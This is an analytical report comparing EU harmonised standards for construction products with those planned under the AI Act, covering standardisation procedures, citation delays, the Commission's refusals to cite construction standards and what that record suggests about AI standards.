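# What construction product standards reveal about delegating AI Act compliance to standards bodies

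## How EU law turns a technical standard into proof of compliance

A harmonised standard is a technical document that a private European standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. The law sets broad requirements for a kind of product, for instance that it must not endanger its users. The standard supplies the detail, such as test methods and limits, and a manufacturer who follows it can usually rely on that as evidence of compliance. The EU regulates lifts, toys and pressure equipment in this way. It has used a version of the method for construction products since December 1988, first under a directive and then under the Construction Products Regulation (CPR). In 2024 it extended the method to artificial intelligence through the AI Act, which places detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants.

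The method has run into serious trouble in construction. Manufacturers have waited years for usable standards, and the Commission has refused to give legal effect to more than a hundred that the standards bodies had finished. How far that experience applies to AI depends first on how similar the two fields are, and their procedures are very similar. The same organisations write the standards, largely under the same rules, and the Commission then decides whether to give them legal effect.

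### The New Approach of 1985

Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to remove technical barriers to trade by putting the technical detail into directives, product by product. The British trade minister Paul Channon told Parliament in March 1985 that harmonisation had been "disappointingly slow", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 27 March 1985 vol 76 cc220-1W* (1985). On 7 May national ministers, meeting as the Council (1985), adopted a resolution on a "new approach", partly to halt the spread of "excessively technical separate Directives for each product". Speed was a large part of the case for delegation from the start, and Channon reported that the new arrangements would simplify and speed up the setting of product standards, as Hansard's *HC Deb 22 May 1985 vol 79 c450W* (1985) records.

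Under the four principles the Council set out, legislators would set only "essential requirements", chiefly on safety, and standards organisations would draw up the technical specifications, which would stay voluntary. National authorities would have to presume that a product made to a harmonised standard met the essential requirements, but a producer who chose another way would have to prove that the product met them.

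The 1985 design included two safeguards. First, legislators were to word the essential requirements precisely enough for authorities to enforce them and for certification bodies to certify products against them directly, even if no standard existed. If standards came late, a manufacturer could therefore go to an independent body. Second, a member state or the Commission could challenge a bad standard before a committee of national officials, and the Commission could then remove it from the official list.

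The EU overhauled the scheme in 2008 and named it the New Legislative Framework, and legislators modelled the AI Act on it. As Gornet and Maxwell (2024) describe in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, manufacturers check their product against the essential requirements, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which lets the product circulate throughout the EU. For some products, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must do the checking.

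### Who CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are

The current rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which has applied since January 2013. The Commission proposed changes to it in October 2026. An annex names three European standardisation organisations: CEN for most fields, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. The Regulation allows the Commission to send its requests only to these three.

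CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are private associations. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards institutes, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, and anyone who wants to help write a European standard normally starts at one of these institutes. Experts come from companies, research institutes and public bodies, or work independently. Gornet and Maxwell note that the expert's institution pays a membership fee to the national institute, after which the expert can ask to join a European working group. By their count, almost 33% of CEN's publications originate in the international body ISO, and 73% of CENELEC's originate in ISO's electrical counterpart, the IEC.

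Writing standards for legislation is a minority of CEN and CENELEC's work. According to a 2015 Commission report, summarised in the European Parliament's *European standardisation* (2015), around 20% of European standards began with a Commission request. The two bodies thus run a general-purpose system built around what industry wants to standardise, and fit the Commission's requests into it.

### From the request to the vote

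A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a Commission decision that sets out what the standard must cover and the deadline for adopting it. The Commission consults the standards organisations, stakeholder groups and sector experts, then submits the draft request to a committee of member-state representatives, which can block it by a qualified majority. Once the Commission adopts the request, the standards organisation has one month to accept or refuse it. Since a 2022 amendment, only delegates of national standards institutes may make that decision or adopt the finished standard. Under the Regulation, the Commission cannot force the organisation to accept, and the only penalty for lateness is financial. An organisation with an EU drafting grant normally receives the money only if it adopts the standard within the period set in the request.

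A technical committee then drafts the text by consensus. For the AI Act, this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up together in June 2021. European Commission officials attend its meetings as counsellors and observers to spot quality problems early. According to the Commission's published answers on AI standards, they do not draft the text.

As a second check, outside experts known as HAS consultants (for "harmonised standards") compare drafts with the request and the law. The Commission pays a contractor to maintain the pool of experts. According to the industry association Eurovent, they replaced the earlier "New Approach consultants". The present arrangement dates from August 2022, when Ernst & Young won a two-year contract, extendable by two years, with a budget of €10.8 million. Assessments resumed in mid-October, according to CEN-CENELEC's *restart of the HAS assessment system* (2022).

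CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*, dated March 2024, sets out the sequence of checks. When the committee believes its text is ready for outside review, staff at the management centre shared by CEN and CENELEC take up to 15 working days to look for likely faults. The committee then has four weeks to revise the text. Next, a consultant has 35 calendar days to report one of three results: compliant, lack of compliance, or conditional compliance. The consultant reports conditional compliance when the only problem is the dates of other standards the text cites.

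The national institutes then put the draft out for comment and vote on it, a stage called the enquiry. The consultant assesses this draft too, but a negative assessment does not delay the vote. If the vote is positive, the consultant finds no problems and the technical content has not changed, the committee can decide by simple majority to skip the final ballot and go straight to publication.

Otherwise the staff check, revision and consultant's report are all repeated before the formal vote, and at this stage a negative report suspends the ballot. The committee can ask for a meeting, or challenge the assessment and receive a reviewed version within 21 days. The vote can go ahead without a new report if the committee fixes the problems within seven weeks, but if it needs longer, it must resubmit the text. CEN-CENELEC (2023) had told its committees more bluntly that the vote would start only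 after a compliant assessment. A positive vote leads to ratification, which makes the text a European standard.

The consultants have less formal power than this suggests. They may not draft, help to build consensus or instruct the committee, and their verdict does not bind the Commission, which reaches its own conclusion later. If a committee cannot satisfy the consultant, it can also "unlink" the standard from the legislation, temporarily or permanently, by deleting the annex that ties the text to the law. This requires the approval of CENELEC's technical board. The standard then appears as an ordinary European standard, which manufacturers can buy and use but which is not a candidate for legal effect.

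### From publication to citation

After the national institutes approve a standard by vote, they publish and sell it, and the European organisation offers its reference to the Commission. Under Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission and the standards organisations assess whether the standard complies with the original request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must then publish its reference "without delay" in the *Official Journal* of the EU, a step called citation. The Journal prints only the standard's number and title, and the text stays with the standards bodies.

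Article 10 leaves the Commission to judge whether a standard is good enough and sets no time limit for that judgment. For the AI Act, the Commission describes a substantive review that begins only after CEN and CENELEC have published a standard.

The Commission used to publish its lists of standards as communications in the C series of the *Official Journal*, which carries notices. Since 1 December 2018 it has cited and withdrawn standards by implementing decision, a binding legal act published in the L series with the legislation. The construction list on the Commission's *Construction products (CPD/CPR)* page consists of a long communication of 9 March 2018 and a decision of 19 March 2019 that changes some of its entries, so the two must be read together.

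Court rulings, above all one holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law, led to the new formality. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) calls the procedures that the Commission added in response necessary, but acknowledges that they made the process more burdensome and less efficient. The switch from notices to Commission decisions also gave officials a reason to be strict, because a decision is a legal act, and the Commission may have to defend one that includes a doubtful standard.

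Once a standard is cited, it carries a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a product complying with the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. An authority that thinks otherwise has to prove it. The presumption is limited to those requirements, which is why each harmonised standard has an annex matching its clauses to articles of the law. Firms may legally show compliance in other ways, since the Regulation defines a standard as something "with which compliance is not compulsory". Gornet and Maxwell doubt that this option matters much commercially, because proving conformity by other means costs more and takes longer, leaving firms that want to stay competitive with little choice.

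Under Article 11 of the Regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection with the Commission if it considers that a harmonised standard falls short of the law. Manufacturers, consumer groups and the standards organisations have no such right. The Commission consults experts or the relevant committee, then decides whether to cite the standard, cite it with a restriction or not cite it. If the standard is already cited, the Commission decides whether to keep or withdraw the citation. Refusing a citation is easier than withdrawing one, because the committee of member states can only advise on a refusal but can block a withdrawal. Article 11 does not apply where a product law has its own objection procedure, as the 2011 CPR does. The Commission found in its evaluation that users consider the whole system of objections "too long, cumbersome and inefficient".

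### How long it takes

The Commission puts the average time from requesting a standard to citing it at 6.1 years. CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) used this number to correct the eight-year average mentioned in a March 2026 debate between a European Parliament committee and the responsible commissioner. The Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) contains the breakdown, in slides that Commission officials showed to national delegates.

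| Step | Who controls it | Before the 2012 Regulation | Evaluated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the request | Commission, with member states | 0.8 to 1 year | 1.7 years |
| Accepting the request | Standards organisations | 0.4 years | 0.1 years |
| Drafting, up to adoption | Standards organisations, with consultants' checks | 2.9 to 5 years | 3.1 years |
| Offering the standard to the Commission | Standards organisations | 5.4 years | 0.3 years |
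| Assessment and citation | Commission | no data | 0.9 years |
| Total | | 9.5 to 11.8 years | 6.1 years |

Nearly all the improvement comes from finished standards spending less time waiting before the organisations submit them. Drafting is no faster than the low estimate for the earlier period, and the Commission now takes longer to write its requests. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the Commission proposed measures in October 2026 to bring the average down to four years.

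The two sides disagree about who is responsible for the remaining six years. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* attributes "around half" of the total to the organisations themselves and most of the rest to the extra procedures of harmonisation. It reports that harmonised standards written from scratch in Europe took 3.1 years to draft in 2024, against 2.6 for ordinary European standards. For standards based on ISO or IEC texts, the figures were 4.4 and 2.7 years. The half-year gap in the first pair roughly matches the 24 weeks that the timetable allows for two rounds of staff check, revision and consultant's report, but the match is partly coincidence because most standards finished in 2024 were started before the staff check existed. The 1.7-year gap in the second pair is too large for waiting time alone to explain. A likelier cause is the work of adapting a text written for a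 world market to fit an EU law, which the standard's legal purpose would require even without the consultants.

An average time to citation also leaves out standards that the Commission has not cited. In 2017 the Commission's internal database listed 596 harmonised standards that the standards organisations had submitted but the Commission had not cited, according to the European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard*, and an advisory panel on simplifying EU law urged the Commission to reduce the backlog.

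Under the Regulation, a standard is "harmonised" once a European organisation has adopted it at the Commission's request, whether or not it has been cited in the *Official Journal*. In CEN-CENELEC's *Harmonized standards under CPR* (2023), Commission officials use a more careful term, "candidate" harmonised standard, for a finished text that still awaits citation. A manufacturer can buy a candidate, build to it and pay a laboratory to test against it, and still have no presumption of conformity to show an inspector. The same is true of a revised standard, because citation applies to a particular edition. Until the new edition is cited, the legal effect stays with the old one. The European Commission found that most of the harmonised standards now cited in the *Official Journal* are more than five years old.

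## What construction law and the AI Act each ask of a standard

The standards bodies and the Commission follow much the same procedure in both fields, but the two laws use the finished standards differently. Under the CPR, a manufacturer must use a cited standard if it covers their product. The standard prescribes how to measure the product, usually without setting a minimum level of performance. Under the AI Act, using a cited standard is optional. A provider (the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name) that uses one gains a presumption that the system itself meets the law's requirements. Problems with construction standards that come from the shared procedure should therefore carry over to AI more readily than those that come from compulsory use.

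The AI Act has to be compared with the 2011 version of the CPR, which was in force while the backlog of uncited standards built up. Its replacement is taking over in stages. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2011/305* (2011) gives January 2026 as the date the old law partially ends and January 2040 as the date it is fully repealed.

### A standard for measuring products

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 305/2011* (2011) contains "basic requirements" for buildings and civil engineering works, but none for the products that go into them. Member states decide how strong, fire-resistant or well insulated a building must be, while the EU harmonises how manufacturers express their products' performance. For each kind of product, a harmonised standard lists the "essential characteristics", the properties relevant to the basic requirements, and gives a method for assessing them. It also prescribes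 the routine checks a manufacturer must run in the factory.

The results go into a declaration of performance, which the manufacturer must normally draw up before selling a product that a harmonised standard covers. The declaration identifies the product type, its intended use and the standard applied, and lists the essential characteristics for that use. The manufacturer must state the performance for at least one of these characteristics, taking account of the rules in the country of sale, and writes "NPD", for "no performance determined", beside those with no stated performance. The manufacturer is responsible for the figures, and authorities must presume them accurate unless there are objective reasons for doubt.

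The standard for an insulation board sets out how to measure its thermal conductivity, and each country decides how much insulation a wall needs. Thermal conductivity is the heat, in watts, that flows through a square metre of the material, one metre thick, for each degree of difference between the two sides. Suppose the manufacturer tests a board by the standard's method and declares a conductivity of 0.035. Dividing the thickness in metres by the conductivity gives the thermal resistance, so a 10-centimetre board has a resistance of 0.10 / 0.035, or about 2.9. That is enough in a country that requires a wall's insulation to reach 2.5, but in one that requires 4, the builder needs 14 centimetres of the same material. The manufacturer can use the same declaration in both countries. Neither the declaration nor the CE mark means that the board insulates well enough for a particular wall, and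 a board that insulates badly can lawfully carry the mark as long as the declared figure is right.

The standard determines which figure the manufacturer may print. For instance, damp insulation conducts more heat than dry insulation, so the humidity at which a laboratory stores its samples can change the result, and more for some materials than for others. A shared method lets an architect compare boards from different countries. But if the method is poor, every manufacturer has to publish the same kind of misleading number, because the law allows almost no alternatives.

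When the Commission cites a new construction standard, it sets a "coexistence period" during which manufacturers may use it. After that period, the standard becomes "the only means" of drawing up a declaration for the products it covers, apart from simplified procedures for, for example, very small firms and custom-made products. Manufacturers may not advertise a better figure from a different test, because any information about a listed characteristic must match the declaration. Member states must end conflicting national provisions and use the harmonised methods in their own building rules. A European assessment document, the other route to the CE mark, is available only if the standard does not fully cover the product, for example because its test method is unsuitable.

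The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which began the replacement of the CPR, called this "a rather exceptional situation" among EU product laws and said that the construction CE mark is often misunderstood. Construction is thus an unusual example of the method the AI Act copies. On this point the AI Act is closer to the laws on toys and lifts, where the mark means that the product meets requirements.

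### A standard for judging systems

Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, contains the presumption of conformity. If a high-risk system conforms to all or part of a cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, as far as the standard covers them. Those articles deal with risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

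Article 17 requires providers to run a quality management system. The first paragraph of Article 40 does not mention it, yet the Commission has requested a standard for it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and added a paragraph that refers to a presumption covering the part of the Act that contains Article 17. Providers can probably expect a cited quality management standard to carry the presumption, but the wording supports this less firmly than it does for Articles 8 to 15.

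The AI requirements cover much more than measurable physical properties. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the standards must address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Existing international AI standards tend instead to protect the objectives of the organisation using the system. A bank, for example, can manage the risk of a lawsuit over its lending software well without making the software fair to applicants.

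Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, requires a system that shortlists job applications to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". The provider must declare that level, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. This is the closest thing in the AI Act to a declaration of performance. The difference is that the accuracy must be "appropriate" as well as honestly reported, and the Act does not give a number. Article 10 also requires the provider to look for biases in the data that could lead to discrimination, and to correct them.

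Suppose the provider tests the system on 500 women and 500 men, and human recruiters have judged 100 of the women and 200 of the men to be qualified. In both groups the system shortlists 80% of the qualified candidates and 5% of the unqualified. It agrees with the recruiters in 905 of 1,000 cases, so the provider could declare an accuracy of 90.5%, although a system that rejected everyone would score 70%. By one common measure the system is fair, because its error rates are the same for women and men. But it shortlists 20% of the women (100) and 35% of the men (175), and a test that compares those rates would flag it. The error rates also depend on the recruiters' judgments, which may be biased.

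A standard could in principle name the right measure, the largest acceptable gap and the make-up of the test group. But the JRC doubts that standards can prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expects them mainly to set general requirements for how providers choose metrics and thresholds, show that they are suitable and document the evidence. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* also notes that the legal requirements depend on a system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Under this approach, the standard would specify how the recruitment provider should justify comparing error rates instead of shortlisting rates and what records to keep, but not whether 90.5% is enough.

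The Act itself imposes some limits on testing. To check for ethnic bias, the provider may need data on applicants' ethnic origin, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. Under Article 4a, added in July 2026, a provider may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must delete the sensitive data once the bias is corrected.

In construction, public authorities set the level through national building rules when the standard leaves it open. No authority does this in advance for the recruitment system. The provider picks a level, and a regulator may challenge it later. If the provider followed a cited standard, the regulator must start by presuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. This gives JTC 21 a say in how much unfairness is tolerable. Construction committees may settle that kind of question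 only when the Commission's request allows them to set minimum levels. The AI Act may therefore delegate more than the CPR does, even though its standards are voluntary.

### When a missing standard brings in a notified body

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who checks a high-risk system before it goes on the market. Under "internal control", the provider checks its own system and documentation. Otherwise, a notified body assesses the system. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the July 2026 amendment.

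| Type of system | Provider has fully applied cited standards | No cited standard, or provider has not fully applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | Notified body |
| Recruitment, education and the other uses listed in Annex III | Internal control | Internal control, with no presumption for whatever the standards do not cover |
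| AI in products under certain other EU safety laws | Procedure in the product law | Procedure in the product law, without any option to avoid a notified body that depends on applying standards |

If a standard is missing, the recruitment provider loses legal certainty but can still assess its own system. The face-recognition provider can do so only if the Commission has issued common specifications and the provider has applied them. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part. A market surveillance authority replaces the notified body for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions.

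A finished standard still awaiting citation would probably not help the biometric provider. Article 43 covers the standards "referred to in Article 40", which concerns those whose references the Commission has published. The rules for biometric systems and the other Annex III uses begin to apply on 2 December 2027. If no suitable standard or common specification is in place by then, providers of new biometric systems will need outside assessment.

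This fallback resembles the one the Council designed in 1985, when it wanted legal requirements precise enough for certification bodies to apply without a standard. The AI Act's requirement of "an appropriate level of accuracy" is probably not that precise. A notified body that assesses a face-recognition system without a standard has to decide for itself what error rate is acceptable. Another notified body could decide differently, and the provider may choose which one to use.

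A construction product with no harmonised standard can get the CE mark only through a European assessment document. Without that document, the manufacturer has to deal with each country's rules. Most AI providers would not face that barrier, but they would have to meet their legal duties even if no one had written down how.

### Five expectations for AI

The 2011 CPR also took over hundreds of standards that CEN and CENELEC had written under the law it replaced, the Construction Products Directive of December 1988. If the Commission refuses to cite a new edition, manufacturers can usually keep using the old one, which stays in force. The AI Act began with no harmonised standards. International standards existed, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, even ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, has goals and definitions that do not match the Act's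 quality management rules. If the Commission refuses to cite an AI standard, providers could therefore be left with no harmonised standard to use.

Taken together, these similarities and differences suggest five things to expect of AI standards. Each could turn out to be wrong.

1. AI standards will arrive late. Drafting from scratch takes time, and the JRC reported in 2024 that work was already slower than expected because committees struggled to agree on new projects and their scope. Lateness against the original timetable is no longer a prediction. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because standards were not ready. What remains uncertain is whether they will also miss the new dates. The Commission's assessment has taken 0.9 years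 on average, so CEN and CENELEC would need to submit the main standards by about January 2027 to have them cited before December. Citation by then would count against this expectation.

2. The Commission will refuse to cite drafts that depart from the law. The same institution makes the decision in both fields, and it has already turned down more than a hundred construction standards. The European Commission wrote in 2022 that recent construction drafts could "rarely be cited", mainly because of legal deficiencies. The faults may be nearly opposite, however. A construction committee can exceed its powers by writing in a minimum performance level that the Commission did not ask for. An AI committee is more likely to write too little, and the JRC warned that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption. Prompt citation of the first AI standards, in full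 and without restrictions, would tell against this expectation. That would be reassuring only if the texts were demanding.

3. People will dispute the legal status of AI standards and the right to read them. The case here is weaker, because a construction manufacturer must follow a text that it has to buy, while an AI provider can decline. Still, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) listed an EU court ruling on free access among the threats to the AI Act's presumption of conformity. Rejected job applicants would also have reason to want to see the test that a recruitment system passed. The expectation fails if the high-risk rules operate for several years without a serious legal challenge to a cited AI standard or to the price of reading it.

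4. Outdated standards will stay in force. Every revision has to go through assessment and citation again, and AI techniques change much faster than insulation boards. Voluntary use should limit the damage, since a provider can abandon an old standard and prove compliance some other way. Biometric providers have less freedom, because departing from the cited text sends them to a notified body, even if their own method is better. Nobody can test this expectation until the Commission has cited a first edition and the committee has revised it. It would look wrong if the Commission then cited revised editions within months of receiving them.

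5. Industry will exert its influence mainly through scope and test methods. Construction committees usually cannot set the required level of performance, so a company that wants an advantage has to seek it in which products the standard covers and how laboratories test them. AI committees make the same choices, and also decide how much freedom providers have in picking their own metrics. The seller of the recruitment system above would gain from a standard that compared error rates and ignored shortlisting rates. Both laws call for balanced representation of interests, but a balanced list of participants does not guarantee a balanced text. The best evidence against this expectation would be drafting records in which consumer groups, trade unions or public authorities won changes to scope or testing over the objections of large companies. Attendance figures alone would prove little either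 way, since many of the people with the necessary technical knowledge work in industry.

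## The Commission's refusals to cite construction standards: numbers and reasons

Between July 2013, when the CPR took full effect, and the end of 2018, the European Commission refused to cite 131 finished construction standards. Most of the recorded faults were mismatches with the law or the Commission's requests. Committees had added requirements, created performance classes without permission or kept the vocabulary of the repealed directive. Commission officials blamed poor drafting, with good evidence, but many committees were also working from requests written in the 1990s, which only the Commission could replace.

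### How many standards the Commission refused

The figure of 131 comes from *Key elements of hENs under the CPR* (Mikkeli and Tinto, 2019), a presentation by two officials in the Commission department responsible for construction products ("hENs" are harmonised standards). They made their criticism at the standards bodies' own event, in Brussels on 4 December 2019. The programme, in CEN-CENELEC's *Harmonized standards supporting Construction Products Regulation (CPR)* (2019), also lists speakers from CEN-CENELEC, the British standards institute BSI and the industry association Construction Products Europe.

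About a third of the 131 standards the Commission had blocked, or roughly 44, were new, and the other 87 or so were updates of existing ones. At the time, 444 construction standards were cited. Dividing 131 by 444 does not give a refusal rate, because a refused update usually left an older edition in force. The Commission assessed another 19 candidates in 2019 and had cited none of them by the date of the event.

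Domenico Tinto, one of the two officials, gave a second count at a June 2023 webinar for drafting committees. CEN-CENELEC published the slides. By then the Commission had rejected 140 standards and had cited one since 2020. Tinto's slide does not give a starting date for the 140, but the two totals almost certainly overlap, so adding them would count some standards twice.

The Commission turned down 19 standards in 2019 alone, so the difference of nine does not show how many it turned down after 2018 either. Many of those 19 were probably repaired versions of standards already among the 131. Fourteen consisted of an edition published between 2013 and 2016 plus an amendment from 2018 or 2019. One was the 2014 edition of EN 54-3, on fire alarm sounders, with a 2019 amendment. In November 2023 the Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal*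 (2023) still listed the standard's 2001 edition. Research for the UK government found that such gaps leave manufacturers confused about which edition to test against.

In March 2021 the European Parliament complained that only 12 of the 444 standards were new ones issued since the CPR's adoption. The Commission had cited 94 standards between 2014 and 2018, so most of those 94 were presumably revisions. Christian Doleschal, the German MEP responsible for the Parliament's report, described a "broken system" that had registered no harmonised standards since December 2018, according to Agence Europe's *Convergence of views between MEPs and European Commission on need to revise*. He exaggerated slightly, since the Commission's list contains at least five that it cited in March 2019, including standards for smoke detectors and insulating glass.

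### The grounds for refusal

Mikkeli and Tinto sorted the faults into 13 categories and reported the share of standards with faults in each. "Mandate" is the old name for a standardisation request.

| Fault | Share of standards affected |
|---|---|
| Requirements outside the annex that ties the standard to the law, including voluntary marks | 28.5% |
| Inappropriate wording, errors or language from the old directive | 26.6% |
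| New or modified threshold levels | 21.7% |
| Essential characteristics that were new, missing or different from the mandate | 21.3% |
| New or modified performance classes | 20.3% |
| Problems with the rules on factory control and on who checks the product | 18.4% |
| References to national requirements | 12.6% |
| Pass/fail criteria | 12.1% |
| Other or undefined issues, such as fire | 11.6% |
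| Similarity to other refused standards | 9.7% |
| Scope | 7.2% |
| Dangerous substances | 6.3% |
| Opposition from a member state | 2.9% |

The percentages add up to 199%, so a refused standard had about two kinds of fault on average. All thirteen percentages fit a total of 207, but none is a possible share of the 131 standards. For example, a fault in 37 of the 131 would come out as 28.2% and a fault in 38 as 29.0%, so the table's figure of 28.5% cannot be a share of 131. Mikkeli and Tinto do not explain the larger total, which may include amendments counted separately, or standards that the Commission refused at first and cited after correction. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to which faults were common, but readers cannot use it to work out how many of the 131 standards had each fault.

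The two officials named the 19 standards they assessed in 2019 and described the recurring faults, but did not say which standards had them. To illustrate the main categories of fault, suppose a committee is revising a standard for fire alarm sounders, and its draft explains how a laboratory should measure loudness. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 305/2011* (2011) requires such a method.

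The committee then adds a rule about what manufacturers must print on the packaging, which buyers might find useful but which has nothing to do with measuring loudness. Because a cited construction standard is compulsory, such a clause can look like a legal duty. The usual fix is to delete it. By June 2023 CEN-CENELEC was removing clauses on marking, labelling and packaging from its drafting guide.

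Next, the committee sorts sounders into three classes by loudness and requires every sounder to reach at least 90 decibels. Article 27 restricts both steps. The standards bodies must use any performance classes the Commission has created, and if there are none, they may create their own only on the basis of a revised mandate. Minimums, which the law calls threshold levels, likewise depend on the mandate. Since countries must align their building rules with a cited standard, a committee that sets the class boundaries also limits what those rules can require.

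The draft may also describe a sounder that passes the tests as "conforming". That word comes from the old directive, under which manufacturers declared conformity instead of performance, and it can give the test result the wrong legal meaning. In their presentation, Mikkeli and Tinto attributed about 26% of rejections to concepts from the old directive, but that category also covers other errors and poor wording, so the old directive's share must be smaller.

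Suppose fire authorities now want to know how reliably a low-pitched alarm wakes people, and the mandate from the 1990s does not cover this. If the committee adds a test for it, the standard's list of characteristics will no longer match the mandate. Without the test, the standard lacks something that national authorities need. The Commission has to revise the mandate before the committee can solve this, however carefully the committee drafts.

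The most common fault in 2019, undated references to other standards, is not in the table. Almost all of the 19 standards contained such a reference or cited a standard that did. An undated reference points to whatever edition is current. If the committee responsible for the cited standard changes a test, the legal requirement changes too, and the Commission has no chance to review it. Mikkeli and Tinto considered this incompatible with legal certainty, because harmonised standards had "become somehow part of the EU law".

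Dated references cause a different problem, which Anne Minne, chair of CEN's committee on glass in building, described at the 2023 webinar. The harmonised standard for laminated glass, cited in 2006, refers to test methods published in 1998. These methods have since been revised twice, but manufacturers must still use the 1998 version for the CE mark. In 2019 the Commission also objected to dated references to outdated or withdrawn editions. A reference can go out of date between the time a committee finishes its text and the time the Commission assesses it. AI standards that draw on ISO and IEC documents could have the same problem.

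### Drafting errors or outdated mandates?

Mikkeli and Tinto mainly blame the "(mainly formal) quality" of what CEN submitted. They reported that even in 2019, drafts contained well-known faults that a quick reading should have caught. By then the CPR had applied for more than six years, and committees did not need a new mandate to remove old terminology or delete a packaging rule.

The outside consultants' results support the officials. From April 2018 to November 2019, the consultants completed 110 assessments of construction standards, nearly all of them drafts, and found that 107 lacked compliance and three complied partly. In the other sectors, 35% of the 1,072 assessments were positive and 57% found a lack of compliance. Construction did far worse, but first attempts at harmonised standards often fail in the other sectors too, and AI committees should expect the same. A failed assessment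 is not a refusal to cite, and most came while the committee could still correct the draft.

Industry agreed with part of the criticism. Alexandre Beltrão of Tata Steel, who led CEN-CENELEC's working group on construction strategy, and Christophe Sykes, head of Construction Products Europe, introduced the 2023 webinar. In their slides, they acknowledged that the law had moved from declaring conformity to declaring performance while the standards "were not rewritten". They added that the mandates dated from the 1990s and nobody had updated them, although technology and national building rules had changed. Tinto's slides at the same webinar also listed outdated mandates among the problems, and by then the two sides disagreed mostly about emphasis.

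Outdated mandates could explain a large share of the refusals. A new mandate could have fixed unauthorised classes or thresholds, mismatched characteristics and many disputes over scope. Together, these faults affected between 22% and 71% of the refused standards. The range is wide because one standard can have several of them. The Commission had known since 2011 that the new law was coming into force, but work on replacing the first mandates began only in late 2021. This problem should not affect the first AI standards, because the Commission wrote the request for them recently and with the AI Act in mind. It could affect later editions if the Commission does not keep the request up to date.

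An old mandate seems to have made it difficult, but not impossible, for the glass committee to get its standards cited. By June 2023 the Commission had rejected five of the committee's revised standards and two new ones. But three of its 18 cited standards dated from the CPR period, and the Commission had cited two in March 2019, for coated glass and insulating glass units, so the committee could write an acceptable text in some cases. The totals don't show whether the seven refused texts were worse or simply needed changes that the mandate did not allow.

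The yearly figures in Mikkeli and Tinto's presentation help to date the trouble.

| Year | Standards offered by CEN | Standards cited by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 29 | 43 |
| 2011 | 26 | 26 |
| 2012 | 45 | 17 |
| 2013 | 64 | 60 |
| 2014 | 30 | 23 |
| 2015 | 89 | 25 |
| 2016 | 57 | 18 |
| 2017 | 20 | 19 |
| 2018 | 17 | 9 |

From 2010 to 2013 the Commission cited 146 standards while CEN offered 164. Over the next five years it cited 94 while CEN offered 213. The Commission may cite a standard the year after CEN offers it, so the two counts do not cover exactly the same standards, but the change is too large for this delay to explain. The change also coincides with the first citations under the CPR, in 2014. This timing fits both main explanations, because the new law exposed old habits in drafting and old assumptions in the mandates at the same time.

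The timing fits less well with Doleschal's account, which traced the problem to *James Elliott*, an EU court ruling of October 2016 that treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In the two years to the end of 2015, CEN had already offered 71 more standards than the Commission had cited, so the ruling is unlikely to have started the problem. It could have made the problem worse, because some of those standards were probably still waiting for a decision and the Commission may have refused them after the ruling.

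Stricter enforcement by the Commission better explains what happened in 2019. Mikkeli and Tinto reported that the 19 standards from that year were better on average than earlier ones, yet the Commission cited none of them. Almost all of them had undated references, a fault that had not been common enough earlier to get its own category. Even if all the earlier standards listed under "other or undefined issues" had this fault, they made up less than 12% of the total. Either committees suddenly began to leave out dates, which is hard to believe, or the Commission had started to enforce a rule that it had previously applied loosely or not at all. The move to formal citation decisions in December 2018 may have encouraged this stricter enforcement.

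Committees also had to stop relying on their replies to mandates, in which they proposed which standards they would write. At the 2023 webinar, the Commission's Oscar Nieto told them that these replies no longer counted and that a candidate standard had to match the original mandate. Even then, the Commission would accept standards written under an old mandate only in extraordinary circumstances. CEN-CENELEC was still removing references to the replies from a drafting guide it had published in 2020. These restrictions came too late to explain the 131 refusals, but they make the single citation since 2020 a poor measure of drafting quality, because committees could rarely submit standards in the usual way.

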